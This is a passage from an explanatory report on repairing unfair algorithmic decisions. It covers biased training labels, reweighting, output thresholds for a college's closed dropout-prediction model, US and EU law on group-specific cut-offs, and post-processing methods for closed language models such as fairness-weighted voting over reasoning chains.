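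They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model on records of people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon to predict who was innocent, then set thresholds to satisfy either equal opportunity or equalized odds. They estimated what would happen if police used the repaired model to choose whom to search across the city. The table shows the share of innocent people the police would target.

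| Group | Equal opportunity: people in the records | Equal opportunity: whole city | Equalized odds: people in the records | Equalized odds: whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Both repairs equalized the rates in the records, but in the city the burden fell more heavily on every other group than on white people. Nobody has searched a random sample of New Yorkers, so these figures depend on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou assumed that people of the same race in the same precinct have the same mix of other features whether or not the police stopped them. Those features include officers' reasons for suspicion, which exist only for people they stopped. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact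 percentages are uncertain.

The same study describes a remedy that doesn't change the model. When estimating error rates, the lender can weight each recorded case by one divided by its chance of entering the records. If past officers approved a quarter of applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant of that kind counts four times. The lender then uses the weighted error rates to choose thresholds.

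For this, the lender needs the applications of people it refused, or at least data on the population it wants to serve. Past approvals must have depended only on recorded features. If an officer turned people away because of something they said in an interview, the weights will be wrong. The lender must also have approved some applicants of every kind. The lender in the example can't use this method, because the old officers approved nobody in group B with a score below 0.7. It would have to lend to some of these people to find out how many repay.

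### When a fairness constraint undoes the bias

In the cases so far, biased records made the repair go wrong, but under other conditions a fairness constraint can correct the bias and even make decisions more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves this for two kinds of bias against group B. In labelling bias, the records list a random share ν of group B's actual positives as negatives. In under-representation, the training data is missing some of group B's positives or negatives, again at random. Both can occur together, and the data on group A is accurate.

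Suppose a lender has records of 3,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group are good prospects. Of these, 80% would repay, compared with 20% of the others. The lender wants as many correct decisions as possible, so it should approve the good prospects in both groups. But its records wrongly list half of group B's repayers as defaulters. According to the records, only 40% of group B's good prospects repay, so a model trained for accuracy refuses everyone in group B.

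Under equal opportunity, a lender that refuses everyone in group B must also refuse everyone in group A, where the records are right and half of the people repay. Refusing everyone would contradict 1,750 of the 4,000 records. Approving the good prospects in both groups contradicts only 950, and it also satisfies equal opportunity in the records, with a true positive rate of 80% in each group. The best policy according to the biased records is therefore also the best in reality.

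Let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is 20% in the example. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's actual positives and negatives that remain in the data. Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality ensures that the right policy fits the biased data better than refusing everyone does, and the second ensures that it fits better than approving everyone. Both hold if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, however severe the bias, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain in the data. If group B were 90% of the population in the example, the first inequality would fail and the constrained model would refuse everyone.

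Other constraints do worse. Equalized odds fails under labelling bias for the same reason as at the clinic, because unrecorded positives look like false positives. It does work if positives are missing from the data, but demographic parity can fail in that case. If half of each group deserve approval but half of group B's deserving applicants are missing, the right policy approves half of the group-A applicants in the data and only a third of the group-B applicants, so it appears to violate parity.

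Blum and Stangl impose the constraint during training. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show why group-specific thresholds can achieve the same result. If s is the true probability for someone in group B, the probability according to the biased records is

s′ = (1 − ν)s / [(1 − c)s + c], where c = β₋/β₊

This distorts the scores but never reverses the order of two people in the same group. In the lending example, nobody is missing, so c is 1 and every score in group B is half of what it should be. Good prospects score 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the others score 0.1 instead of 0.2. The lender can restore the right decisions by setting group B's threshold between 0.1 and 0.4. The lender needs the scores to do this, because the model's yes/no decisions are the same for everyone in group B.

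The lender doesn't need to know how large the bias is, which is the main attraction of the result. But it does need to know several other things:

- Group A's records are accurate, and the bias runs only against group B.
- Both groups have the same true base rate, and the best classifier has the same error rate in each.
- The omissions in group B are random among actual positives, and among actual negatives if some of those are missing.

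None of these assumptions can be confirmed from the biased records alone. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to crimes for which groups offend at similar rates and are arrested at very different ones. In the health-care tool study, by contrast, black patients were sicker, so a constraint that assumed equal need would have been wrong.

Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the assumptions. They allow the best classifier's error rate to vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than one half. They also extend the result to other kinds of data and models, provided the best classifier is fair on the true data and sufficiently robust. When the error rate is the same for everyone, they prove that the two inequalities are necessary and sufficient for recovery.

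### Does changing the data work better?

People who favour upstream change would respond to a skewed sample by collecting more data. Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that this can narrow gaps in error rates between groups when the labels are sound. They trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, and measured how often the models missed high earners among men and among women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the difference between the sexes by 40%. The researchers also found signs that sampling more books written by the less represented sex could eliminate a gap in predicting book review ratings.

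More data did not solve the whole problem, though. Chen and colleagues fitted the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ

to each group's results, where n is the number of training cases and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. From these curves they estimated that, on the income task, the gap in missed high earners would never fall below about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positives would stay at about 8. Such estimates are rough because δ lies far beyond the range of the data.

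The remaining gap suggested which features to collect. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. "Manager" may cover too wide a range of jobs to predict women's pay well, so more detailed job categories might help. A similar analysis of intensive-care patients' notes found that error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Group thresholds could equalize such error rates but would not show which information is missing.

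Collecting more cases does not help if the new labels have the same bias as the old ones. At the hypothetical clinic, ten times as many patients would only give a more precise estimate of the false 22%. Mislabelling may also be a more serious problem than underrepresentation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data with changing some of their positive labels to negative. Changing the labels affected fairness considerably more. It lowered the group's true positive rate in particular, and even a small amount of mislabelling could matter.

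Biased labels also complicate the advice to add features, because a new feature may help the model reproduce the bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites research in which leaving out certain features improved predictions of the true outcome.

Developers can try to correct the labels or reweight the cases, but they need to know how the bias arose. Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting works when labelling bias is the only bias. The lender with 4,000 records can give each recorded repayer in group B a weight of 3, so that repayers make up half of group B, as they do in group A. A model trained on the weighted records then approves group B's good prospects. But the lender can calculate this weight only if it knows that the two groups' true repayment rates are equal.

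Reweighting can fail when the labels are biased and the data are also unrepresentative. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B deserve approval, and the features identify them perfectly. The records list half of the 200 as undeserving and omit two-thirds of the 600 who are undeserving. That leaves 400 people, 100 of them with a positive label. If a quarter of group A also has a positive label, the groups' rates already match and reweighting changes nothing. But a model that rejects everyone in group B now fits the data as well as the right policy does. Equal opportunity would still recover the right policy if the two inequalities hold, so in this case repairing the outputs works better than reweighting the data.

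*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method in which the developer states the assumptions in a small program that describes how the bias arose, for example that some labels in one group are too negative while all labels in the other group are correct. The training then takes this description into account. The program can also describe biased features, such as a lender's measure of job stability that counts days worked in the past three years and so underrates women who took maternity leave. Writing the assumptions down makes them easier to criticize, but they may still be false.

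### Do fixes to the data help people who are refused?

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what they could do to get one, such as pay off a credit card or reduce another debt. Researchers call this recourse. Two groups can have equal approval rates even if refused applicants in one group have to change much more than those in the other.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested three data-level fixes on five data sets about credit and income. The fixes were reweighting; uniform resampling, which copied cases from under-represented groups; and preferential resampling, which copied or removed cases near the boundary between approval and refusal. For each fix, they trained three types of model and used three methods to find the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval.

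Reweighting often improved the usual fairness measures. On Taiwanese credit data, for example, it raised women's true positive rate under logistic regression from 73% of men's to 91%. But the average extra distance that disadvantaged applicants had to cover rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121 with reweighting and to 0.0125 with uniform resampling, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. These differences are small in absolute terms, although distances differed significantly between the methods overall.

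Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling, which did better on two other measures of recourse, but the evidence is weak because the differences between methods on those measures were not statistically significant. Resampling also overcorrected in some cases. On the income data, it brought the rates of positive predictions for men and women close together, but women's true positive rate went from slightly below men's (over 90% of their rate) to 1.6 to 1.8 times men's. For some groups the study sampled as few as 14 refused applicants, and it did not test group thresholds, so it cannot show whether repairs of the outputs affect recourse more or less than repairs of the data.

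### When later training reverses an upstream fix

Many companies now buy a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) asked how this fine-tuning affects the fairness that the original developer built in.

Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. The background of the picture, water or land, stood in for a social group, because water birds appeared on water more often than on land. They trained the base models with a penalty for treating the two backgrounds unequally, at strengths from zero to very high. They then fine-tuned each base model on new pictures, with a separate fairness penalty, and compared the accuracy and gaps of the resulting models.

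Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, as earlier research also found. But the stronger the base model's original fairness constraint was, the less accurate the fine-tuned models were at a given fairness gap. The fairness criterion used for the base model affected this trade-off more than the one used during fine-tuning, and matching the two gave no consistent advantage.

A simplified mathematical model explains how both can happen. The base model combines a set of internal features so that the influence of the protected attribute nearly cancels out. Fine-tuning keeps the features but changes how the model combines them, so the influence can return. If the base model had suppressed the influence strongly, restoring it takes large weights, but the downstream company's own fairness goal limits their size. The company therefore has less room to improve accuracy.

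The experiments probably exaggerate how lasting this effect is, because fine-tuning changed only the last layer of each network, and retraining every layer could produce new internal features. Pictures of birds are also a poor substitute for data about people. Still, a company that buys a model advertised as fair has to measure the gaps between groups again after fine-tuning. If it finds a gap, the model may be less accurate than if the supplier had left the base model unconstrained and the company had set group thresholds itself.

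## What happens when an organisation can change only the outputs?

A company that fine-tunes a purchased model can change how it works, but many buyers receive only a score for each person. The vendor decides what the model predicts, which features it uses and how to train it.

Colleges often work this way when they buy software that predicts which students will not finish, so that advisers can contact those students. Some vendors deliver ready-made predictions, while others sell a platform that automatically picks a model and trains it on the college's data. McConvey and colleagues studied a public college in Ontario, Canada, that had bought such a platform. Its staff could see little of how the platform processed their data, and they could not change the algorithm it chose. They could improve the model only by supplying new features.

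A buyer could add new features, which can move the fairness-accuracy frontier, but can't predict how a closed model will use them. A contract could also give the buyer the right to audit the model or have it retrained. McConvey and colleagues point out that many public institutions lack the expertise to write or enforce such terms, and that a single college has little bargaining power in a market with few vendors.

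### Six repairs on one college's records

McConvey and colleagues tested what a college in this position could achieve by adjusting outputs. They used the records of 168,550 students entering their first semester, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. They could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a research model of the same general type, an ensemble of decision trees. They used half of the records to train the model, a quarter to calibrate it and set up the repairs, and the remaining 42,138 for testing. They treated the finished model as closed.

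A positive prediction here means that the student will complete the programme in the permitted time. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the model expects to succeed, and no adviser calls. A false negative is a student who would have finished anyway but takes up a place on an adviser's list. ("Struggling" is a loose term, because the college counts everyone who withdrew, failed or transferred as unsuccessful, whatever the reason.)

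Before trying the six repairs, the researchers calibrated the scores of domestic and international students separately. The table shows how this changed the results. "Flagged" means predicted not to succeed.

| Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.1% → 96.6% | 47.6% → 56.1% | 16.8% → 12.2% |
| Men | 87.6% → 93.1% | 32.1% → 40.6% | 29.4% → 23.0% |
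| Domestic | 87.5% → 92.1% | 37.4% → 43.8% | 29.6% → 24.4% |
| International | 93.7% → 98.1% | 41.3% → 56.3% | 14.4% → 8.4% |

Calibration cut the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 5.5 percentage points to 3.5. But the gap in false positive rates between domestic and international students more than tripled, from 3.9 points to 12.5, although McConvey and colleagues say that it widened "slightly".

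The false positive rate also rose in all four groups. The researchers had added artificial records of unsuccessful students to the training data to balance the two outcomes, which probably made the raw scores too low. Calibration raised the scores, so more students scored above the threshold. Based on the published rates, the model missed about 4,300 of the 11,100 unsuccessful students in the test set before calibration and about 5,200 afterwards. The gap between women and men narrowed partly because the model flagged fewer people, since true positive rates close to 100% leave little room for a gap.

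The researchers then applied six repairs to the calibrated scores, one attribute at a time. The last three columns show how many of the 42,138 predictions each repair changed.

| Repair | How it works | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Picks one threshold for everyone, weighing fairness against accuracy | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Rescales each group's scores separately | 23 | 0 | 0 |
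| Reject option | Changes uncertain predictions according to group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions with a high estimated bias | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a second model to find and change predictions that seem to depend on group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets each group's threshold so that half the group passes | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

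Decoupled classifiers unsurprisingly changed almost nothing, since rescaling each group's scores is a form of calibration and the scores were already calibrated. GetFair kept accuracy within 0.3 points of its previous level, but a single threshold can do little to narrow the gap between groups with different success rates.

Modification with bias scores closed the gender gap in true positive rates by predicting success for nearly everyone. True positive rates rose to 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men, but false positive rates also rose, from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. By the published rates, about 3,400 of the 4,842 students whose predictions changed were struggling students who dropped off the advisers' lists. This is the clearest example of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, because a dashboard that tracked equal opportunity would show an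 improvement.

The method's target was a gap of at most 5 points. Women and men were already within 3.5 points of each other, so it was probably a third category, students of unknown gender, that led the method to change thousands of predictions. This group had a true positive rate of 66.7% and only 42 students in the test set.

Group-balanced conformal prediction brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closest together, at between 44% and 50%, but it also implied flagging about half of all students. In McConvey and colleagues' example of a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. They regard flag rates of roughly 8–25% as realistic. The repair did catch more struggling students, since the false positive rate for women fell from 56.1% to 12.1%, but advisers can't tell from a list of half the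 students whom to call first.

### Corrections in the wrong direction

Reject option and bias mitigation both require specifying which group is disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues built versions that label the smallest group as disadvantaged. At this college, that group was international students, but they were already more likely than domestic students to get a positive prediction.

Reject option, the older repair, changes only decisions near the threshold, in this case those for students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Bias mitigation trains a second model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then corrects predictions in the smallest group. Both methods widened the gap. The researchers then reran reject option with a different rule that favoured the group with the lowest rate of positive predictions.

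| | True positive rate: domestic / international | False positive rate: domestic / international | Flagged: domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, no repair | 92.1% / 98.1% | 43.8% / 56.3% | 24.4% / 8.4% |
| Reject option, favouring the smaller group | 88.3% / 98.3% | 38.4% / 58.2% | 28.7% / 7.9% |
| Bias mitigation, favouring the smaller group | 92.1% / 99.0% | 43.8% / 77.3% | 24.4% / 4.4% |
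| Reject option, favouring the group with fewer positive predictions | 94.8% / 95.7% | 49.9% / 46.2% | 20.6% / 11.9% |

Bias mitigation changed the predictions for 706 international students, all from "at risk" to "will succeed". About four in five of them did not succeed. McConvey and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 different random starting points and got the same result every time, because the same group was smaller each time. With the other rule, the method changed no predictions. Its internal checks work only when the group it is meant to help is a minority.

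A college that installed either method could easily miss the problem, because the rule failed only for residency. For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest rate of positive predictions, so the rule adjusted predictions in the right direction. McConvey and colleagues argue that the limits of procurement leave institutions unable to detect or override such an error. But they found it by comparing error rates before and after the repair, which requires only scores, group membership and outcomes. The college has all of these, though it may lack someone with the time and training to make the comparison.

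### How much of the failure comes from post-processing itself?

The last row of the table shows the best result in the study, although McConvey and colleagues give it little emphasis. Once reject option favoured the right group, the gap in true positive rates shrank from 6.0 points to 0.9, and the gap in false positive rates from 12.5 points to 3.7. The flag rates stayed within the realistic range. The published rates imply that overall accuracy fell by less than half a point.

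This also shows that one of the reported failures was avoidable and came from the choice of method. McConvey and colleagues found that modification with bias scores could not bring the residency gap below 5 points without predicting failure for every student. Reject option, using the same scores, got both gaps below 5 points.

The six repairs did not include the most obvious one, the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalized odds. Judging from the published rates, separate thresholds would probably have worked reasonably well. If the college had used the pre-calibration decisions for women and the post-calibration decisions for men, which amounts to a stricter threshold for women, the true positive rate would have been 93.1% for both groups. The gap in false positive rates would have been 7 points instead of 15.5, and the college would have flagged 17% of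 women and 23% of men.

Some of the other problems result from the researchers' choices. They adapted four of the six methods considerably. For example, group-balanced conformal prediction was designed to make statements of uncertainty equally reliable across groups, but they used it to equalize rates of positive predictions. They also set its target at 50%. With a target of 82%, the overall rate before the repair, the college would flag 18% of each group and make the same total number of calls as before. The realistic range of 8–25% is also an estimate, based on the research model's flag rates rather than on how much advisers can handle.

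The study covers one college and simulates the limits on access. McConvey and colleagues had no figures on the vendor system's predictions, so they could not check whether their model resembles it. They don't expect the exact rates to carry over, but they do expect the general pattern to recur, with unstable results for small groups and corrections that assume the wrong group is disadvantaged. That seems reasonable, because these problems depend more on the repair method and the data than on the model. The study shows that a buyer can make matters worse by applying a published method without checking its assumptions, but it doesn't show that output-only repair must fail.

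Even the successful repair made the model miss roughly 500 more struggling domestic students and about 280 fewer struggling international students. A buyer who can change only the outputs has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, though a vendor with a better model might have avoided it.

### Small groups, missing labels and changing populations

The unknown-gender category combined non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with no gender on record. It had 154 members in the whole data set and 42 in the test set. Of those 42, 18 succeeded, and the model correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 (66.7%). Three of the repairs raised this to 13 (72.2%), a gain of one student. The 95% confidence interval for the original rate runs from 43% to 88%, so the college can't tell how badly the model performs for this group or whether a repair has helped.

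Some methods handle small groups badly by design. The researchers' version of decoupled classifiers predicts failure for everyone in a group with fewer than 20 cases, because such a group has too little data to fit a separate adjustment. They also tried a seventh method, xOrder, but had to abandon it. It works with only two groups, and their data had three gender and four age categories. Even a two-group comparison of domestic and international students would have taken months of computing and over 100 gigabytes of memory.

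Intersecting groups are smaller still. Splitting the 42 students of unknown gender by age and residency would spread them over eight groups. The six repairs avoid this by handling each attribute separately, but they produce three sets of predictions. A student could be flagged after the repair for age but not after the repair for residency, and none of the methods has a rule for combining the predictions. The approach of Globus-Harris and colleagues for overlapping groups would give a single prediction per student, but it needs enough cases in every group.

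The college had no usable labels for many groups. It knew for only 47% of students whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues left that attribute out of the fairness analysis. A college that wanted a separate threshold for first-generation students would have to decide which threshold to apply to the other 53%. If it used the ordinary one, first-generation students who hadn't answered the question would get no benefit from the repair. The college's data contained nothing on race, ethnicity or disability, and even a buyer that estimates missing labels needs some true ones to check the estimates.

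Repairs can also go out of date. International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and in 2024 the Canadian government capped student visas. The study's records end in 2023. The researchers split the records at random, so they tested the repairs on students from the same years as the students used to set them up. A college that chose thresholds using these records would apply them to international students admitted under different rules.

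It would also be slow to discover any problem. It can't calculate error rates for students admitted after the cap until it knows whether they completed their programmes on time, which will take years. Until then, it can monitor only demographic parity among the usual criteria. A vendor may also update the model, and the buyer's old thresholds can then produce quite different error rates. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that provide for regular audits and entitle the buyer to retraining when circumstances change.

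### Does the law allow a separate threshold for each group?

The law varies by country and by type of decision. For their Ontario college, McConvey and colleagues note that Canadian human rights frameworks let institutions use demographic data to promote equity. American law is stricter about some decisions.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination in the United States. As *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) explains, a 1991 amendment forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race in employment-related tests, which ended the "race-norming" of aptitude scores. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a city violated Title VII's ban on different cut-offs when it separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. An employer that buys a hiring model and sets a separate threshold for each race would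 risk violating the same ban.

Employers may also be liable if they leave a gap alone. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. According to JD Supra's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance*, the federal agency that enforces Title VII warned employers in 2023 that they may be liable for the algorithmic tools they use, for example if a less discriminatory tool was available and they did not use it. So an employer with a biased hiring model could face a disparate impact claim if it did nothing and a disparate treatment claim if it adjusted the scores by group.

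*Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts and agencies accept certain machine-learning fairness techniques without holding the employer liable for disparate treatment. The need for such a proposal suggests that the legal question is unsettled. King and Wang (2024) explain how to use AI to design less discriminatory selection procedures that bring in more women and minorities with less risk of violating Title VII. A model with a smaller gap between groups under one common threshold would avoid the need for different cut-offs. The vendor would have to build that model, but a buyer that sees only scores can still compare products and choose the better one.

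In consumer credit, the federal government has recently withdrawn much of the pressure to close gaps between groups. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, issued a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule establishes that the act does not cover disparate impact. It also restricts the use of characteristics such as race or sex to select customers for special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders could offer credit to groups they had underserved. These programmes were one of the few clear ways for a lender to take group membership into account.

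The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The same month, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). These changes follow an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

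These rules could change again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). For now, federal law gives American lenders less reason to look for gaps between groups. It still prohibits them from treating applicants differently because of their race or sex, so thresholds that differ by either remain hard to defend.

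New state rules on automated decisions will also apply in Colorado and California from 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Colorado's law replaces an earlier, broader AI act that never took effect.

The European Union has moved to make it easier to look for bias. Its data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for bias detection and correction, but only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop AI for uses such as hiring and credit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this provision with Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The amendments came into force in July 2026.

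An organization may use the sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including artificial or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, document its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article permits deployers to look for bias but doesn't require it. Separate duties for high-risk systems do include checking for bias, but the same reform delayed many of these duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

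Two of the conditions affect the choice of repair. Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data, so a buyer relying on Article 4a can't send its ethnicity records to the vendor and ask for a better model. This favours repairs the buyer can make alone. But the duty to delete the data is hard to reconcile with group-specific thresholds, which require each new person's group for as long as the system is in use. It is unclear from the text whether bias counts as "corrected" while the correction is still being applied.

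A repair that needs group labels only during setup, such as the FRAPPÉ correction of Ţifrea and colleagues, fits the deletion rule better. A European buyer that holds people's other features could fit the correction, delete the labels and keep using the result, although it would need new labels to check later whether the gap had reopened. Article 4a also covers only what data an organization may process. Equality law governs whether the organization may treat two people with the same score differently because of their ethnicity.

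## Can the outputs of language models and other generative systems be repaired?

A company that rents a commercial language model has even less access than the Ontario college had. It sends text and receives text, sometimes with a few probabilities. The repairs it can make depend on how it uses the model. Some organizations use a language model to classify or rank people, for instance to sort job applications. Someone can record those people's groups and outcomes, so all the fairness criteria above apply to the decisions. Others use a model to write text or make pictures. A picture of a doctor, for example, has no recorded outcome to check it against and no threshold to move, and often nobody has decided which groups to compare.

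### Getting scores from a closed model

A company can classify people with a language model by writing out each person's details and asking a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the company can use the probability of the "yes" token as a score.

Most training-time methods need access to a model's internals, which the developers of closed models keep secret. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, describe a repair that needs only the model's token probabilities. It relies on the theoretical result that the best classifier under equalized odds depends only on the true probability of each combination of group and outcome. The method therefore prompts the model for these probabilities. When the task is to predict income, one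 prompt asks whether the person's income is high or low, and two more ask for the person's group, once assuming a high income and once assuming a low one.

Suppose the groups are men and women, and the model gives one person a 0.6 probability of having a high income. It gives a 0.3 probability that the person is a woman if the income is high, and 0.5 if it is low. Multiplying gives 0.18 for a woman with a high income, 0.42 for a man with a high income, and 0.20 each for a woman and a man with a low income. Logistic regression calibrates these four numbers using people of known sex and income. An ordinary fairness method, such as exponentiated gradient or the linear program of Xian and Zhao, then fits a small classifier that turns the four numbers into a decision. The company doesn't need to know a new person's group, because the classifier uses the model's estimate instead.

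Xian and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o and three open models. They used two data sets on incomes and one each on reoffending, occupations described in short biographies, and toxic comments. The method worked on all five data sets, and results tended to improve with more capable models.

With the open models, the researchers could also train fair classifiers on the model's internal representation of each person, which contains thousands of numbers. On one income data set, the four elicited numbers gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness when there were fewer than 1,000 training cases. With more cases, classifiers trained on the original table did better, and with the most data, those trained on the internal representations did best. The four numbers leave out much of what the model has computed, but a classifier can learn from them with few examples, so eliciting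 them suits a company with few labelled cases.

Asking the model about the group usually helped, but not on the reoffending data, where its answers identified a defendant's race only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When the provider returns only text

Providers may withhold some or all of the probabilities. GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so at least eight of the 28 occupations were missing from every answer. Xian and colleagues had to give the missing occupations a very low value. They suggest sampling many answers to the same question, or asking the model to state its confidence in words, if a provider returns no probabilities. Their own experiments used token probabilities.

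Sampling is slow because a precise estimate takes many answers per person. If a model would answer "yes" 70% of the time, the share of "yes" among 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 525 answers. Like the lender that kept only its decisions, a buyer with a single yes/no answer for each person cannot restore the ranking through any later repair.

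### Voting among answers from one model

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The wording is partly random, so the same question can lead to different chains and different answers. Taking a majority vote over many chains often raises accuracy, and it works like an ensemble whose members all come from one model.

Suppose a model labels a certain type of black defendant "high risk" in 60% of its chains, and white defendants with the same record in 40%. With one chain per person, the gap is 20 percentage points. With a majority vote over 21 chains, the shares become about 83% and 17%, by the same arithmetic as for the 21 medical-image models, and the gap grows to about 65 points. Voting makes each decision less random, but it cannot remove the model's tendency to rate these black defendants as higher risk, because all the chains share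 it.

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, found that voting can widen gaps between groups. When a small Llama model moderated online comments, the equalized-odds gap between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims was larger with voting over 32 reasoning chains than with a single chain.

Their remedy is to give biased chains less weight in the vote. They generated 255,000 reasoning steps from questions in BBQ, a set of test questions that invite stereotyped answers, and had GPT-4o-mini label each step as biased or unbiased. They trained a small model on these labels to score the fairness of new steps. A chain's score r is the average over its steps, and its weight in the vote is

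w = exp(r/τ) / Σ exp(r′/τ), summed over all the chains

The number τ controls how much fairness counts. In one example, a chain that treated a defendant's race as irrelevant scored 0.93, and a chain that cited it as a risk factor scored 0.70. The first chain counts about three times as much as the second when τ is 0.2, and the second has practically no influence when τ is 0.01.

Hall and colleagues compared this method with a single chain, a plain vote and a prompt that told the model to be fair. They used the same scoring model for every task without retraining it. The method reduced the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants by 25–75% when predicting reoffending. It reduced gaps across religion and sexual orientation by up to 40% when moderating comments, and gaps between men and women by more than 20% when identifying occupations. Accuracy didn't fall significantly,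 and for comments it rose by about four points. The fairness prompt sometimes narrowed gaps too, but it substantially reduced accuracy.

These gains are useful but leave much of the unfairness in place. For comments about religion, the gaps in true and false positive rates added up to more than 60 points before the repair, and most of that remained. With a Mistral model on the reoffending data, the weighted vote had a larger equal opportunity gap than the plain vote, although its overall equalized-odds gap was smaller. The prompts for that task also stated each defendant's race, and none of the three baselines left it out, although doing so might have prevented some of the biased reasoning.

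The labels are weak as well. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 75% of steps, but most steps are unbiased, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. The model tended to flag any mention of a group, even when the mention was harmless. Hall and colleagues expect their method to miss biases that appear only in statistics across many chains, with no stereotype mentioned in any single chain.

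### Combining different models

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that different models trained on overlapping data acquire shared biases, so their errors are never fully independent.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, combined models from a pool of more than 50. They used BBQ questions for which the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. One describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a taxi and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Their bias score simplifies to the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype.

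A "router" model first picked the models most likely to answer each question neutrally. A vote among the chosen models was less biased than the router's top choice alone on all eight social dimensions. Passing an answer along a chain of models could increase bias, because later models built on earlier mistakes. Letting the models debate often gave the lowest bias but took about 27 times as much computation as using one model. A "committee", in which one model drafts a joint answer and the others approve or reject it, took less computation than debate. With seven models, it lowered the age bias score from 0.25 to 0.10.

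The result is weak evidence about decisions on real people. Du and colleagues trained the router to find neutral models and tested only questions whose correct answer is neutral. A system that always answered "can't be determined" would score perfectly but be useless for choosing among job applicants.

### Steering the mix of generated content

A user can measure how often different kinds of people appear in the pictures or text a model generates. In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) show how to match any chosen mix of people by requesting more outputs than needed and selecting among them.

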